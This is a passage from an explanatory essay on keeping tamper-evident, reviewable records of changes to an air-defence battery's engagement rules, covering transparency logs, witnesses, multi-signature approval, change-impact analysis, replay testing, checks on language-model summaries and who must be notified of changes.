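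Each doubling of the log adds one 32-byte hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Proving the oldest entry in a hash chain of that length would take about 34 megabytes of hashes. A single battery making 20 changes a day would take about 144 years to fill such a log, while a thousand batteries sharing one would fill it in about 52 days.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, used a growing tree of this kind so that nobody has to trust the log's keeper. Auditors challenge the keeper to prove that particular entries remain and that the log is consistent with what they saw before. In tests, the software handled more than 1,750 new events and more than 8,000 audits a second, far beyond what a battery's change record needs. Crosby and Wallach contrast this with commercial "write only" devices,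 whose buyers have to trust the device to work correctly. Their own method depends on auditors issuing challenges, because a keeper who is never challenged can cheat freely.

### Checkpoints and proofs of growth

The investigator's test is reliable only if her copy of R is, so the keeper issues *signed checkpoints* at regular intervals. Each one states the log's name, the number of entries and the root, and is signed by the keeper. Older texts call a checkpoint a signed tree head. Checkpoints make it possible to detect that the newest entries have been discarded, because the number of entries drops below the number in an earlier checkpoint.

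The keeper must also show that the log has only grown. Suppose the battery adds E5 and E6. The new tree has the old four-entry tree on its left and the two new entries on its right, so its root is H(R, S), where S is the hash of the new pair. A lawyer who kept yesterday's checkpoint already has R. The keeper sends her S, and she computes H(R, S) and compares it with today's root. If somebody has altered E3 overnight, the left side no longer hashes to R and the comparison fails. Other sizes need more hashes, but *SoK* (2023), a survey of such logs, explains that the number grows only with the logarithm of the log's length.

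The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Issuers sometimes certify an impostor, and because the log is public, the site's real owner can notice. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes the main rule, which is that browsers accept a certificate only with proof that a suitable log contains it. The equivalent rule for the battery would be that the guns reject any configuration without proof that it was logged.

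The current specification is *RFC 9162*, published in 2021 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. It replaced an earlier version and is still labelled experimental. The IETF's *RFC 9943*, published in 2026, is a closer fit for change records. It describes a service that accepts signed statements of any content, adds them to an append-only log and returns a receipt for each. It covers software supply chains, though the design is expected to work for other supply chains too. A change record is such a statement, and each gun could store the receipt beside the configuration.

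### Witnesses

A dishonest keeper can still maintain two logs. He can show the one without E3 to the battery commander and the one with it to the inquiry, and each log grows properly and passes every test above. If the two readers compared checkpoints, they would find that the keeper had signed two different roots for the same number of entries, which would be strong evidence against him, but they may never compare them.

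A *witness* makes this comparison for them. It is a separate party that stores the last checkpoint it received from the log. The keeper sends it each new checkpoint with a proof of growth, and the witness checks the proof and adds its own signature. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, which software developers wrote for logs like these, the signature means that the witness has verified the checkpoint's consistency, and readers can require a minimum number of such signatures before they trust the log. A related specification, *tlog checkpoint*, forbids a log from signing a checkpoint that conflicts with an earlier one.

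The number of signatures readers should require depends on the number of witnesses. If there are five witnesses and readers accept any two signatures, the keeper can show one log to witnesses 1 and 2 and a conflicting log to witnesses 3 and 4 without any witness acting dishonestly. If readers require three, any two groups of three share at least one witness, who would have to sign two contradictory checkpoints. Requiring four raises the overlap to at least three witnesses, but readers can't accept new checkpoints while two or more witnesses are offline.

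Witnessing every entry separately would take too much work on a busy log. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) therefore has the witnesses sign one checkpoint per batch, in an extension to Google's Certificate Transparency server. Two logs can also witness each other. In the cross-logging scheme of *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017), log B records the signed roots of log A, and a monitor recomputes each one from A's entries. B can't incriminate A with an invented root, because the root would need A's signature. In *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (2002), Maniatis and Baker proposed tying together the histories of services that distrust each other. These services might belong to an army and a navy, or to two allies.

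Witnesses don't need to read any entries, so an ally can serve as one without learning the thresholds. For the same reason, a witness will sign a checkpoint even if it covers an absurd entry.

### Several signers, and a stolen key

Witnesses protect the history of the log but don't decide who may add to it. To control additions, a force can require several signatures on each change. Some programmers already do this. Distrust's *commit signing* guide recommends that the automated build fail unless someone who didn't write the change has signed it.

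For the battery, three people might hold keys: the battery's commander, a lawyer who reports to the legal service, and a configuration manager in the engineering command. Each gun stores the three public keys and loads a configuration only when two valid signatures cover the same hash. If each key has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, a thief could approve a configuration in about 3 per cent of years if any one signature were enough, and in about 0.03 per cent of years if two were required. If each signer is out of reach a tenth of the time, at least two of the three are available 97 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent if the same two people always had to sign.

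These figures depend on the keys being independent. If one office issues all three smart cards and can reset their PINs, a thief needs to compromise only that office. The same applies if the three signers report to one colonel, so they should come from separate chains of authority.

If a thief copies the configuration manager's key and signs a configuration with a threshold of 0.60, the guns reject it because it has only one signature. If the guns log rejected configurations, the attempt also raises an alarm. The thief could instead send the 0.60 file to the lawyer as a routine correction, and she might sign it in a hurry. The two-of-three signature rule would then fail with only one stolen key, so it works only if the second signer can see what the change does.

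On Wednesday the manager discovers that the signing key has been stolen. The commander and the lawyer sign an entry that cancels the old key and names a new one. Replacing a key must take two signatures, or the thief could replace the others' keys. Investigators then have to decide which of the manager's past signatures to trust. Everything beneath a checkpoint that witnesses signed on Sunday predates the theft, because the thief can't insert an entry there. The dates in the entries can't be trusted, since the thief can type any date. The manager has to confirm the entries after the checkpoint one by one. If nobody can establish when the theft happened, the manager may have to check every signature ever made with the key.

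A single signature should tighten a rule only for a short time, with immediate notice to the other signers. Some forces may want to let one person tighten a rule without that limit because it seems safe, but a thief with a single key could then raise the threshold to 0.99 and leave the base nearly undefended against drones.

### Units out of contact

A battery under jamming can't reach two signers in other commands, and may have no contact with any witness for days. It can keep a local log with its own chain and checkpoints and hand these over when contact returns. An individual's draft, submitted to the IETF (2026) in August, describes local logs whose signed checkpoints go to outside witnesses, but it is not a standard. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2012), in *BAF and FI-BAF*, designed signatures for logs on weak computers left unguarded in hostile places. An attacker who seizes such a computer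 can't forge or selectively delete the entries it has already made, and anyone can check them.

A battery can also check new configurations without a network. Sigsum, an open design for transparency logs, lets users require proof of logging without opening another connection, because the proof can travel with the data. A courier could bring a configuration on a memory stick along with its signatures, a witnessed checkpoint and a 640-byte proof. The battery can't tell offline whether headquarters has withdrawn that configuration since the courier left, so an enemy who blocks messages can keep the battery on an old version.

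Reconnecting can also create conflicts in the record. Suppose jamming cuts the battery off at 10:00, while it is running version 41. At noon headquarters raises the threshold to 0.95 because a refugee flight is due. At 13:00 drones get through, and the battery commander lowers it to 0.85 under a local emergency rule. When contact returns at 16:00, two entries name version 41 as their predecessor.

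Git users often tidy up such a fork by rewriting one side so that it appears to follow the other. In a weapon's record this would create a false history, in which the battery commander seems to have overridden an order he never received. The keeper should instead keep both branches and add a merge entry with two predecessors, which Git also supports. The merge entry records which value applies from 16:00 and who decided it. Until a commander with authority over both decides, 0.95 is the cautious choice for the refugee flight, although the battery may miss some drones as a result.

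Conflicts that software doesn't notice are more dangerous than those it flags. Suppose the threshold and the rule order are in separate files. During the jamming, the battery lowers the threshold to 0.85, while somebody at headquarters swaps the order of the corridor rule and the confirmation rule. Git would merge the two branches without a warning, because no file changed in both. In the resulting version 42, the helicopter that scores 0.87 appears on the operator's screen again. After every merge, the combined configuration therefore needs approval as a new version.

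Local clocks are easy to set wrong, so the times in a local log are weak evidence. A battery keeping radio silence can often still receive, so headquarters can broadcast its latest checkpoint every hour. If the battery copies the newest checkpoint into each entry, an entry containing the 12:00 checkpoint can't have been written before 12:00. If a witness receives the battery's own checkpoint at 16:00, every entry it covers existed by then. Between those limits, investigators know the order of the local entries but not their exact times.

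Until 16:00 nobody outside the battery holds its latest hash, so a person with the battery's keys could rewrite the last six hours of entries without detection. Swapping checkpoints with a neighbouring unit, or copying the hash into the paper duty log at each change of shift, would shorten that period. If a shell destroys the command post, the entries since the last exchange are lost.

### What the log cannot catch

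All of these methods protect entries after somebody has made them. If the technician plugs a laptop into a gun and changes the threshold in its memory, the log stays intact but doesn't record the change. Requiring proof of logging before a gun loads a file makes this harder, but a person who can alter the gun's software can remove that requirement too. Detecting such an edit requires attestation, which is evidence from the gun itself about what it is running.

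The log protects a false reason from alteration just as it protects a true one. If the author falsely writes "sensor maintenance" and two people sign without asking questions, the log will preserve the phrase exactly. This at least prevents the signers from later claiming to have given a different reason. Under the two-of-three rule, two signers who conspire can create a false record with valid signatures. Requiring all three signatures would force them to recruit another person, but it would also let one absent signer block every change.

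In armed forces, more than in certificate logs, one person can have authority over everyone who maintains the record. A defence minister or president commands the battery commander, the lawyer, the configuration manager and the log keeper, even if their chains of authority look separate on paper. Such a leader could order them to remove E3, rebuild the tree and sign everything again, and the new log would pass every internal test. On this view, the mathematics is irrelevant because it doesn't protect the record from the person with the most power to falsify it.

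A leader can't recall copies that people outside the chain of command already hold. If an ally has received a checkpoint every hour, a rebuilt log won't match the ally's copies, which carry the original signatures. According to *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, the security of Haber and Stornetta's scheme likewise depends on sound hash functions and on certain hash values remaining reliably available. Rapaport and colleagues could find 1.22 million rewritten projects only because an archive outside the project owners' control had kept the earlier versions.

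Sending checkpoints of the log to an ally has limits. The ally can show that somebody altered the log but not what they removed, so someone outside also needs to keep the entries, perhaps in sealed form. The ally may also prefer to stay quiet about an alteration. A leader can stop sending checkpoints, and although an outsider will see the gap, jamming would explain it equally well. Checkpoints also don't prevent a leader from ordering a false entry at the time of the edit.

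The objection is right about prevention and about lies told in advance, but it is much weaker when applied to a cover-up afterwards. Most people who want to hide an edit decide to do so only after something has gone wrong, when the checkpoints are already outside the organisation. To keep version 42 out of the record without leaving a mismatch, the leader would have had to know on 4 May that a helicopter would fly down the corridor that week.

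## Showing lawyers and commanders what a change does

A log can prove who approved version 42 of the rules, but the approval means little if the signers misunderstood the change. Software can show them the change as a list of edited lines, a plain-language description of the changed settings, the set of cases that now come out differently, or the results of running both versions on recorded data. These four displays give quite different impressions of the same edit.

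### The line diff

Programmers usually review a change as a *diff*, a display of the differences between two versions of a file. The common kind works line by line. A plus marks each new line, a minus marks each removed line, and unmarked lines are the same in both versions. For the battery's rule file, the diff from version 41 to version 42 looks like this:

```
+ if score >= 0.85 and in defended_zone: ask_operator
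  if in medical_corridor: hold_fire
- if score >= 0.90 and in defended_zone: ask_operator
  otherwise: hold_fire
```

The lower threshold is easy to spot. The confirmation rule also now comes before the rule that protects the medical corridor, so the software never reaches the corridor rule when a helicopter scores 0.85 or more inside the defended zone. The corridor rule has no mark because its wording is the same, so a lawyer could reasonably conclude that the corridor is as safe as before.

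A reader can work this out from the diff, but only by rebuilding both lists and knowing how the software treats overlapping rules, which may differ between weapons. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes three conventions from XACML, a standard language for rules about who may use which data. Under "first-applicable", which the battery uses, the first matching rule decides. Under "permit-overrides" any matching permission wins, and under "deny-overrides" any matching prohibition wins. If the battery used deny-overrides, the corridor rule would prevail wherever it stood in the list, so swapping the rules would have no effect and the same four-line change would be harmless. Writing protections such as the corridor under deny-overrides would prevent this kind of mistake.

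Line diffs also work poorly for large changes. If the editing tool re-sorts a file of 300 rules, the new threshold is one changed line among hundreds. For a retrained classifier, Git shows only that two binary files differ.

### The field-by-field diff

Software can produce a more readable display if every rule has the same named fields. Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *REGARD*, built machine-readable rules of engagement for software that defends computer networks. Each rule has an identifier, a source, an intended action, a target scope and a constraint such as allow or deny. With rules in this form, a program can compare two versions field by field and print every difference as a sentence. For version 42 it might print:

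- Confirmation rule: the score needed falls from 0.90 to 0.85.
- Confirmation rule: moves from second place to first.
- Corridor rule: moves from first place to second.
- Where both rules fit an object, the confirmation rule now decides. In version 41 the corridor rule decided.

The last sentence is the one a lawyer needs, and it appears only if programmers have built the first-match convention into the display tool and made the tool treat a rule's position as a field. A tool that matched rules by identifier and compared their contents would report only the new threshold.

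REGARD also lets a rule call custom code for complicated decisions. A field diff can show that the code changed but not what the new code does. Plain wording can also mislead a lawyer, who might take "score 0.85" to mean an 85 per cent chance that the object is a drone. Even with an accurate list of settings, she still has to work out which aircraft the change affects.

### Change-impact analysis

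*Change-impact analysis* computes every case that versions 41 and 42 of the rules treat differently. Software then sorts these cases into those that are newly permitted, where version 41 would hold fire and version 42 would not, and those that are newly forbidden, where the reverse is true. The battery always needs its operator's confirmation to fire, so "permit" here means that it offers the object for confirmation.

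Only the score and the corridor matter for objects inside the defended zone, which leaves six cases.

| Score | In the corridor? | Version 41 | Version 42 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.85 | No | Hold fire | Hold fire | Same |
| Below 0.85 | Yes | Hold fire | Hold fire | Same |
| 0.85 to just under 0.90 | No | Hold fire | Ask operator | Newly permitted |
| 0.85 to just under 0.90 | Yes | Hold fire | Ask operator | Newly permitted |
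| 0.90 or more | No | Ask operator | Ask operator | Same |
| 0.90 or more | Yes | Hold fire | Ask operator | Newly permitted |

Version 42 newly permits three cases and forbids no new ones. The technician wanted to permit only the third row, and the other two newly permitted rows are in the corridor. Lowering the threshold alone would change the third row, and swapping the rules alone would change the last. The fourth row, which includes the helicopter at 0.87, changes only with both edits.

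### How software finds the changed cases

A person can fill in six rows by hand, but a policy with 50 yes-or-no conditions has about 10^15 combinations. Fisler and colleagues wrote Margrave, a program that compares access-control policies written in XACML. It turns each policy into a decision diagram, a chart that branches on one condition after another and ends at permit, deny or not applicable. Margrave takes the conditions in a fixed order, merges identical branches and drops conditions that make no difference, which usually keeps the chart small. To compare two policies, it follows both charts together and labels each end point with a pair of outcomes, such as "not applicable before, permit now". The user can then ask for every case with a particular label.

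For the battery, the conditions would be whether the object is in the defended zone, whether it is in the corridor, whether it scores at least 0.85 and whether it scores at least 0.90. These give 16 combinations. Four are impossible because a score can't reach 0.90 without reaching 0.85. Margrave lets users exclude such cases. Of the remaining 12, six are the rows of the table and six lie outside the defended zone, where both versions hold fire.

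In the worked example of Fisler and colleagues, a university adds teaching assistants to its policy on grades, and a careless edit gives them the rights of professors. Margrave lists eight newly permitted cases, and four involve external grades, which only professors should assign. An administrator who sees external grades in the list will notice the mistake, even if nobody has written a rule against it. This is useful for weapons because nobody can write down in advance everything a gun should not fire at.

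Margrave compared two versions of a conference-management system's policy, which had 50 conditions, in 2 milliseconds on a computer of the time. But it printed its results as rows of digits such as 00100101, and Fisler and colleagues concede that this was too raw for end users. Its developers later worked on the problem. A thesis on an improved version, *Margrave*, promises an exhaustive list of the consequences of a "seemingly innocent policy change", and the slides *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis* recommend showing users examples instead of proofs. A lawyer can judge the example "object in the medical corridor, score 0.87, now offered to the operator" without training in logic.

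Later tools for cloud computing use a *solver*, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas or proves that none exist. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) describes how software turns each policy into a formula, then uses the solver to search for a request that only the old policy allows and for one that only the new policy allows. If neither exists, the policies are equivalent, even if they look different. Zelkova, a proprietary tool from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, translates policies into formulas in this way, according to Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*.

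Vatsa and colleagues also compared 546 AWS policies with altered copies of them. In 302 pairs the copy allowed more than the original, in 48 it allowed less, in 44 it allowed more in some respects and less in others, and in 126 the two were equivalent. The solver ran out of time on the other 26. Nearly a quarter of the edits therefore did not change what the policy allowed, but a lawyer who reviewed only the text would have spent time on them. A force using such a tool would also need to decide how to handle time-outs, and the safe choice is to treat them as changes.

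This method can't cover learned components, because the analysis starts from the classifier's score. It can prove what the battery does with an object that scores 0.87, but not which objects will score 0.87. If a 500-megabyte classifier stores each weight in four bytes, engineers would need formulas for more than a hundred million weights to include it. They would also need an exact description of how a helicopter looks to the sensor, which nobody has. Fisler and colleagues left complex conditions out of Margrave and suggested simulation and testing for some of them. If the contractor retrains the classifier without changing the rule file, change-impact analysis returns an empty set, which shows only that the rules still treat each score the same way.

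### The replay test

A *replay test* runs the old and new configurations on the same recorded data and compares what each would have done. It includes the classifier, so it covers the part of the battery that rule analysis can't. Engineers load all of version 41 on a workshop computer, feed it sensor recordings and save the outcome for each track. They should run version 41 twice, because if its results vary from run to run, they can't attribute a difference between versions to the edit. Then they run version 42.

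Suppose the recordings contain 10,000 tracks. Version 41 permits 212 engagements and version 42 permits 231.

| | Version 42 permits | Version 42 holds fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 41 permits | 207 | 5 | 212 |
| Version 41 holds fire | 24 | 9,764 | 9,788 |
| Total | 231 | 9,769 | 10,000 |

Version 42 newly permits 24 engagements and newly withholds 5, so the difference of 19 in the totals understates the change. Of the 24 tracks that can now be engaged, 18 are drones, 3 are birds and 3 are crewed aircraft. The crewed aircraft are a light plane outside the corridor, which scored 0.86, and two medical helicopters inside it, which scored 0.87 and 0.93.

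The engineers can run each edit alone to see which one is responsible. The light plane appears with the lower threshold alone, the helicopter at 0.93 appears with the swap alone, and the helicopter at 0.87 appears only with both. Putting the corridor rule back in first place would therefore protect both helicopters but not the light plane. The lawyer's earlier opinion required only that the corridor rule come first, so it did not address the risk to the light plane.

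The 5 withheld tracks are unexpected, because the table of cases showed that version 42 never holds fire where version 41 would ask. The classifier's hash is the same in both configurations, which rules out the engineers' first suspicion, that somebody had swapped it. The cause is the operator's screen, which displays one object at a time. Five drones flew out of range while the screen was showing objects that version 41 would have ignored. Change-impact analysis took each object separately, so it couldn't reveal that one object can keep another off the screen. Version 42 gains 18 drones and loses 5, and it puts three birds and three crewed aircraft on the screen. A commander might still want the lower threshold, but the reason would be a net gain of 13 drones, not 19 extra engagements.

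### What recorded data cannot show

The replay didn't include an operator, so the engineers had to assume how long she would spend on each object. If she took longer, version 42 might have lost more than five drones. Replay also can't show whether she would have confirmed the helicopter. It can't show how aircraft would have reacted either, because once a gun fires in the replay, the rest of the recording no longer matches what would have happened. Old recordings can't include the changes an enemy will make to his drones once he learns the new threshold.

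Rare objects are another problem. Suppose the engineers correct the rules and test them on new recordings of 300 crewed aircraft, and the battery permits engagement of none of them. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate of wrongly permitted engagements could still be as high as about 1 per cent. With 20 crewed flights a day, that would be one every five days. Even this limit assumes that future flights resemble the recorded ones, and a refugee flight may not resemble anything in the archive. The recordings must also be new, because adjusting the rules until they give the right results on old recordings shows only that they fit those recordings.

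A force that saves space by keeping full recordings only around engagements and near misses can lose the recordings it needs to check a rule change. Under version 41, an object in the corridor was never close to being engaged, so the software may have discarded the helicopter tracks that would have revealed the problem with version 42.

Engineers can fill some of these gaps with artificial cases. *Automated Test Generation for Access Control Policies via Change-Impact Analysis* (Martin and Xie, 2007) reports that hand-written tests often miss some of a policy's behaviours, and describes a way to generate tests from the computed differences between versions. For the battery, the analysis would supply the case "in the corridor, score between 0.85 and 0.90". The engineers could feed a score in that range straight to the rules, though they would still have to find a real image that produces one.

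The opposite method starts from the decisions. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) describes P-DIFF, a tool that infers the rules in force from a system's access logs and watches for changes. Because the log records the combined result of all the settings, the tool works even when they are scattered over many components. Applied to the battery's engagement log, it might reveal that objects in the corridor had begun to appear on the screen, but only after this had happened.

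### A one-page change notice

A legal adviser can't study four displays for every edit, but software can use those displays to fill in most of a one-page notice. If the battery had produced a notice before it loaded version 42, the completed page might have looked like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Version 42 (hash 7c1e…04b9) replaces version 41 (hash a93d…5f20) on guns 1 to 4 |
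| Period | 4 May, 18:00 UTC, to 11 May, 18:00 UTC, then back to version 41 |
| Order | ROEIMP serial 014 permits engagement of uncrewed aircraft and gives no score |
| Change requested | Offer the operator objects that score 0.85 or more, instead of 0.90. Small drones got through on two nights running |
| Other changes found | The corridor rule moved from first to second place when the editing tool saved the file. Nobody requested this |
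| Effect of the rules | In the medical corridor, version 41 always holds fire. Version 42 offers the operator any object there that scores 0.85 or more inside the defended zone |
| Replay on 10,000 tracks from April | 24 newly permitted: 18 drones, 3 birds, 2 medical helicopters, 1 light plane. 5 newly withheld: all drones |
| Not tested | Aircraft types absent in April; operators' real decisions; enemy reaction |
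| Question for the legal adviser | Does version 42 comply with serial 014 and protect medical aircraft? |
| Opinion | No. Do not load version 42. I have no objection to a score of 0.85 if (1) the corridor rule comes first and (2) the operator identifies every object scoring below 0.90 by camera before confirming |
| Signature | Legal adviser, 4 May, 15:20 UTC, for this page and hash 7c1e…04b9 only |

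The adviser can sign this page because it sets out a legal question and the facts she needs to answer it. She doesn't have to certify that the code is correct. The page includes the swap because software computes the effects. The row of untested matters also protects her by recording what she couldn't have known.

Engineers can turn her first condition into an automatic check that rejects any later version in which the corridor rule isn't first. Her second condition depends on the operator, so it belongs in the operator's instructions. The approval procedure determines who else must sign or receive the notice.

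### Can people who don't program read formal rules?

According to slides from the Naval Postgraduate School, which educates US Navy officers, naval forces can command only mission orders that the legally culpable people understand. The school's researchers have worked for years on orders that both people and machines can read. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a report funded by the weapons maker Raytheon, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) write missions in a structured vocabulary, check them for logical consistency and then simulate them. In the hardest of their four scenarios, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's signals. A robot swarm that reacts at once attacks friendly or neutral shipping, while a slower procedure with ethical constraints prevents the attack.

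*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) presents such missions as graphs. Arrows from each task show what comes next if it succeeds, fails for good, or would breach a constraint. The paper includes intelligibility among its criteria and rates its own framework well on it, but reports no test in which commanders read a graph and answered questions about it. The graphs also omit the conditions that decide whether a task has succeeded or a constraint is about to be breached, which developers and commanders find in separate text and diagrams. The battery's threshold would be there too, so a commander could see identical graphs for 0.90 and 0.85.

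Catala is a programming language for turning statutes into code. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, print each piece of code beside the legal text it implements, and expect lawyers to review the code while programmers write it. They tested this approach with 18 French law graduate students who had no programming experience. The researchers planted an error in the code, replacing "less than or equal to" with "greater than or equal to". The students heard a 30-minute introduction and a 15-minute briefing on a section of the US tax code, then read the Catala code for ten minutes and filled in a questionnaire. After 15 minutes of questions and answers, they filled it in again.

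In the second round, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but only two of them had spotted the error, a reversed comparison. In the battery's file, the same error would offer the operator everything that scores 0.90 or less. Merigoux and colleagues call the students' result very encouraging after a two-hour session, and it may be for beginners reading a foreign tax law. The students' answers to the other questions became more positive after the discussion, so a reader's growing confidence is poor evidence that she has understood. Merigoux and colleagues acknowledge that the study lacks scientific rigour.

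Vatsa and colleagues provide the best data on reviewing a change. They asked 41 graduate students and software engineers to compare two access policies that looked different but allowed exactly the same requests. When participants read the raw files, 18 correctly said that the change added no access, and 16 correctly said that it removed none. With a summary of the computed effect, those numbers rose to 39 and 38. In a second task, participants had to list everything a policy allowed when one broad permission was hidden among restrictive ones. The number who did so rose from 25 to 41 with a summary.

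Everyone saw the raw files before the summary, so practice could explain some of the gain. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have raised the three scores to at most 29.5, 28.5 and 33 out of 41, well below the observed scores. A larger doubt is that the comparison task tested whether people imagine changes that aren't there, whereas the danger in version 42 is a real change that looks like no change. The hidden-permission task is a closer match, but it involved only one policy. The participants were also used to software, and the tool summarises access as regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns that few lawyers know.

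The evidence for showing people computed effects is therefore much better than the evidence for teaching them to read code, but it comes from studies of engineers. A force could run its own small test. It could randomly assign legal advisers to receive either the line diff of version 42 or the notice, then count how many in each group spot the corridor. If the difference is close to the one in the cloud study, 15 to 20 advisers in each group would probably be enough to detect it.

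### Summaries written by language models

Language models could quickly write the plain-language parts of the notice. In one example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician edits a policy so that the public can reach only certain songs and lyrics. A language model shortened the exact formula for what the policy allows from more than 4,000 characters to one line, and software confirmed that the line matched the formula.

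The same researchers found that models do much worse when they have only the policy. They asked several models to explain 587 policies and then to predict the outcome of 20 requests for each, half of which the policy allowed. The explanations were fluent and consistent, but the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, predicted only 59 to 68 per cent of the outcomes, where guessing would give 50. When the reasoning models rebuilt policies from their own explanations, 36 to 94 per cent of the rebuilt policies matched the originals, depending on the model. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may well do better, but a reader can't tell from the fluency of an explanation whether it is right.

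*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) shows how such errors can get past a careful person. Wiles had a January 2024 version of GPT-4 translate four legal statements into code. Three of the translations ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong rule, which he noticed only when he prepared the paper. One rule required a satellite to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station, but the code measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude. The same error in a flight corridor would remove its upper and lower altitude limits. The model also left out when a rule applies unless he asked for it, so a summary of version 42 might omit the expiry date. One session with one model is little evidence of how often this happens, and Wiles still found that the drafts saved him work compared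 with starting from scratch.

In his tests, one faulty function always returned "true" and still passed three of its four test cases, because those three expected "true". Reviewers checking a summary should therefore choose cases where a wrong summary and a right one would give different answers. For version 42, they could ask someone who has read only the summary what happens to the helicopter at 0.87, the light plane at 0.86 and an ordinary drone at 0.95. If she answers that the battery holds fire on the helicopter, the summary has left out the swap.

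Software can check a simplified description of a policy change against the exact one. PolicySummarizer, a tool built by Vatsa and colleagues, gives a language model the computed result to simplify instead of the raw policy. It then scores the simplified version by dividing the number of requests that both versions cover by the number that at least one covers. If the score is below a limit the user sets, the tool shows the exact version. This check is needed because, when the tool described what altered policies newly allowed, 298 of 340 descriptions were exact but 25 had essentially no requests in common with the correct answer.

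The threshold for accepting a model's summary of a rule change has to be strict. Suppose a model writes that version 42 "lowers the score for confirmation to 0.85 and keeps the medical corridor protected". Translated back into rules, this summary accounts for 22 of the 24 newly permitted tracks in the replay, but misses the two medical helicopters. It scores 0.92, so a tool that accepted anything above 0.9 would pass it. Vatsa and colleagues recommend requiring exact agreement in high-assurance reviews. For a weapon, the software should also compare the summary with the replay separately for crewed and medical aircraft, where a single omission could kill people.

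## Approving a change and notifying those who must know

The notice for version 42 carries only the legal adviser's signature. She can keep the configuration off the guns by refusing to sign, but her consent alone would not make a change safe, because other people act on what they believe the battery will do. The operator expects certain objects on her screen, and the helicopter pilots expect the corridor to protect them. A force has to decide whose consent a change needs, who must be told before it takes effect, and who can look it up themselves.

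### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is a well-known case of a change that went through review without everyone who depended on it being told. The airliner's MCAS software pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when sensors showed both a high g-force and a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and dropped the g-force condition, so one faulty angle sensor could now set it off.

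Reviewers knew different things about this depending on where they worked. Dominic Gates reported in *The Seattle Times* in 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still contained the figure of 0.6. Boeing had told the FAA staff who judge airworthiness about the low-speed extension, but in a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what pilots must learn. A jury later acquitted the one pilot whom prosecutors charged. The training group's report and the pilots' manuals both omitted MCAS. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

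A mailing list won't stop people who intend to deceive, but it can take the choice of whom to inform away from the person making the change. If the change record links each value to the opinions, tests and manuals that rely on it, software can alert their owners when the value changes. Raising the value from 0.6 to 2.5 would then have alerted everyone who had signed the safety analysis. For the battery, opinion 7 relies on the corridor rule coming first, so the swap would alert the lawyer who wrote it even though the technician didn't know the opinion existed.

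### Who should hear of a change, and how

The crew on watch needs to know of a change most urgently, because they have seconds to act on what the new version shows them. They should be told before it affects their screen, in words they can use: "From 18:00, objects scoring 0.85 to 0.90 also appear. Identify them by camera before you confirm." US Directive 3000.09 requires the operator's display to give "transparent feedback on system status". A version number might satisfy that, but few operators will remember how version 42 differs from 41. The software should hold back a loosened rule until each operator on shift has acknowledged the message, and repeat the message to the next shift. A tightened rule should take effect without waiting for acknowledgement. Only changes that affect what the crew sees or does should produce a message, because a crew that gets thirty a day will acknowledge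 them unread.

The battery commander consents to changes because he is responsible for what the guns do under the changed rules, so he needs the one-page notice in advance. He also needs to hear of changes he can't veto, such as an update by the contractor. Forty old notices would be of little use to an officer who takes over the battery in the middle of a deployment, so software should compare the current configuration with the last baseline that headquarters approved and print a single notice covering all the differences.

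The legal adviser should see any change to what the guns may engage before it takes effect. She should also receive a random sample of the changes that others classed as trivial, because otherwise she can't discover that some were misclassified.

Headquarters must approve changes to any rule it has reserved for itself, as the Sanremo handbook allows it to do. Software can enforce this only if the rule file marks the reserved rules, since a technician editing the file has no other way to know. For the remaining rules, a daily summary to headquarters is enough. One battery lowering its threshold is a local matter, but six doing so in the same week suggests that the enemy has changed its drones or that the order is too strict, and the individual commanders can't see that pattern.

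Testers and weapons reviewers need the material behind the notice, including the training data, the recordings and the results for each type of aircraft. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review new weapons, and the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews extends them to existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function. The United States is not a party, but it reviews weapons under its own directives. Weapons reviewers assess whether international law prohibits a weapon in some or all circumstances, while the battery's legal adviser deals far more often with the narrower question of whether a particular setting complies with a particular order at a particular base. The reviewers could approve a tested range, say thresholds from 0.80 to 0.95, and be notified only of changes outside it.

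Allied units fly through the defended zone, so they need to know the effect of a change before it starts. They don't need the threshold, which would help an enemy who intercepted the message. A sufficient notice would be "From 18:00, light aircraft outside the corridor must call before entering the zone." An ally whose soldiers serve on the guns may also reasonably insist that the change have its consent, because those soldiers answer to their own country's law and their government may have joined treaties that the battery's owner hasn't.

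Legislators decide what kinds of weapon a state should have and on what conditions. For this they need the policies, approvals and exceptions, since a list of thresholds wouldn't help. They also need a few figures on how the process is working, such as how many changes last year newly permitted some engagement and how many emergency changes people extended past their expiry.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

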